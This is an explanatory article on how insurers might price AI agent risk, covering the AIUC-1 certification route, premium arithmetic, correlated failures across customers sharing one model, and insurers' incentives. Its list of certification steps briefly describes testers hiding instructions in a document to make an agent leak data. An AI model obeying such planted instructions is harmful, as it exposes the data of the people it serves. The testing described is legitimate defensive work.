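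No insurer appears to base its prices on a public scorecard, such as the AI Safety Index, or on a leaderboard. Gallagher Re, which has used insurance claims to study security ratings, argues that public benchmarks are not fit for underwriting. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, says they measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, whereas insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers would suffer the same failure at once. He warns that without better tests, the market may end up "defaulting to scale and brand as proxies for safety" (Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

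*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC, recommends almost the opposite, that insurers use test scores as an input when setting prices. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gallagher Re objects mainly to public tests of a general-purpose model, while the AIUC report favours tests of the particular system a customer runs, including its safeguards. A chatbot that can only answer questions about parcels and an agent that can issue refunds may use the same model, but an insurer should expect different claims from them.

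### From an AIUC-1 test to a premium

AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for AI agents, and its route from test to policy is the best documented. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and Mindgard describe most of the steps:

1. The company that sells the agent decides which agent to certify and chooses an auditor from those AIUC has accredited.
2. The auditor collects evidence that the company meets the standard, which has 51 requirements on matters such as security and human oversight.
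3. Testers attack the agent using a library of more than 5,000 scenarios. In some, they hide instructions in a document to try to make the agent leak data.
4. AIUC issues a certificate that lasts 12 months, with new technical tests every quarter.
5. AIUC decides whether to offer insurance and on what terms. A licensed insurer issues the policy and pays any claims.

Reinsurance News reports that AIUC says safer systems get better terms and that the price and availability of cover depend on audit results. But AIUC does not appear to publish how much a given result changes the premium.

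To set a premium, the insurer would also need to know how many tasks the agent handles, what share of its failures lead to claims, and how much the average claim costs. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a year and fails in one of every 10,000, or 100 in total. If 2% of those failures lead to a claim and the average claim costs $20,000, the insurer should expect two claims a year, costing $40,000 in total. To keep claims at 60% of premiums, it would charge about $67,000 a year.

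Insurers can use a test to estimate only the failure rate, and a deliberately hard test may badly overstate it. In OpenAI's data, one kind of misbehaviour was about 330 times more common on hard prompts than in real use. An error that large would raise the $67,000 premium to $22 million. Any underwriter would notice that, but might not notice a threefold error. It is safer to use such a test to rank agents and offer a discount for those that score higher, though insurers would still need evidence that those agents lead to fewer claims.

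The average size of a claim is harder to estimate. Losses from false or fabricated AI content have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $25 million, for a deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup (CSIS). Even if a score predicted the number of failures perfectly, the insurer would still have to estimate their cost.

### Using claims to check a score

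An insurer could check a score by saving each customer's test results, model version and amount of use when the policy begins, then comparing them with later claims. Munich Re's aiSure would allow an unusually direct check, because the policy pays out based on the same kind of measure that the insurer can test beforehand. If Munich Re expected an error rate of 2% and the system made errors 5% of the time, the forecast would be wrong whether or not anyone sued. But this would test forecasts of performance rather than harm, because a mortgage tool can make more errors than promised without injuring anyone.

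For most other products, the record will build slowly. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, but when a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may never have recorded which model the customer used. Other losses will be missing from the data because policies exclude them.

AIUC insures only agents that have passed certification, so it can't tell from its claims whether agents that failed would have done worse. A good test could look useless if every insured agent had scored between 95 and 100. AIUC could learn more by comparing detailed scores among the agents that passed, or by insuring a few that narrowly failed, at a higher premium and with a low coverage limit.

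Models also change faster than claims arrive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold over a one-year policy. By the time a lawsuit about an agent reaches the insurer, the developer may have replaced the model twice. The report concludes that claims records will always lag behind current systems, and proposes testing those systems instead. This is reasonable, but only claims can show whether the tests predict losses, and even old claims would help. If the same testing method had predicted claims for three successive generations of agents, an insurer would have some reason to trust it for the fourth.

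Most of the data will be private, and each insurer will have only a small share. The report recommends that insurers pool incident records, and cites the Closed Claims Project, in which researchers used pooled malpractice claims to improve medical practice and helped reduce deaths sharply. Insurers may be more willing to share records of AI claims than they once would have been, because the records go out of date quickly and give little lasting advantage over rivals.

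### Many customers with the same model

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one model could therefore lead thousands of customers to file claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says insurers can't afford that many simultaneous claims, even if they could absorb a large loss at one company.

Shared faults also distort the claims record. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If their failures are independent, the insurer will usually see between about 4 and 16 claims a year. If all the risk comes from one fault in a shared model, each year it has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is ten claims a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its underwriters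 might credit their safety test for that record. If the fault did appear, the 1,000 claims would count as only one observation about the model.

Scoring each customer separately doesn't reveal the risk that many will fail at once, because 1,000 well-run companies could all depend on the same faulty model. Gallagher Re adds that developers who train for the same narrow benchmarks may make their models more alike, which would make shared failures more likely.

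*Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that they can't currently insure, such as those from failures at the companies that supply models. These exclusions would remove from insurers' claims records many of the failures that a model's safety score should predict. The remaining claims would mostly reflect how well customers had set up their agents.

### Whether money at risk makes insurers honest judges

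An insurer has to pay when it mistakes a dangerous agent for a safe one, while a grader that only publishes grades loses little by being wrong. Stan considers this more concrete accountability than a voluntary code. There are encouraging precedents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the hazards of electricity, and US car insurers fund the institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

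AIUC writes the standard, runs technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. But Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, explains that AIUC's partner insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on claims. A careless certificate could cost AIUC income and future business, but not the full loss, so the partner has the stronger reason to check whether certificates predict claims.

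*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. This may help with the complaint that AIUC's standard rests on its own authority, though AIUC still has a commercial interest in selling insurance.

Insurers can also make money without measuring risk well. For example, an insurer that charges 100 customers $50,000 each and caps every payout at $1 million would collect $5 million in premiums. If two customers a year made the largest possible claim, it would pay out $2 million and keep the rest without using any safety test. A cap also gives the insurer little reason to learn how far losses could exceed it, because an insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same for a failure that costs $50 million as for one that costs $5 billion.

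In theory, such an insurer should lose its safest customers to a rival with a better test, which could offer them a lower price. This mostly didn't happen in cyber insurance, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS discusses. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. CSIS responds that cyber insurers couldn't see inside their customers' systems, and proposes licensed verifiers for AI. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of such verifiers, sponsored the study.

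Better access would help, but the financial crisis showed that insurers can misjudge a risk even with a great deal of their own money at stake. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* says that some insurers guaranteed complex mortgage securities they could not properly assess, suffered heavy losses and had to be rescued. Their guarantees had made the securities look safer to everyone else. A certificate with insurance attached could have the same effect on buyers of AI agents. If an insurer offers a discount for a certified agent, it may expect fewer claims, or it may only want the business. Outsiders can't tell which until insurers publish claims alongside the scores.
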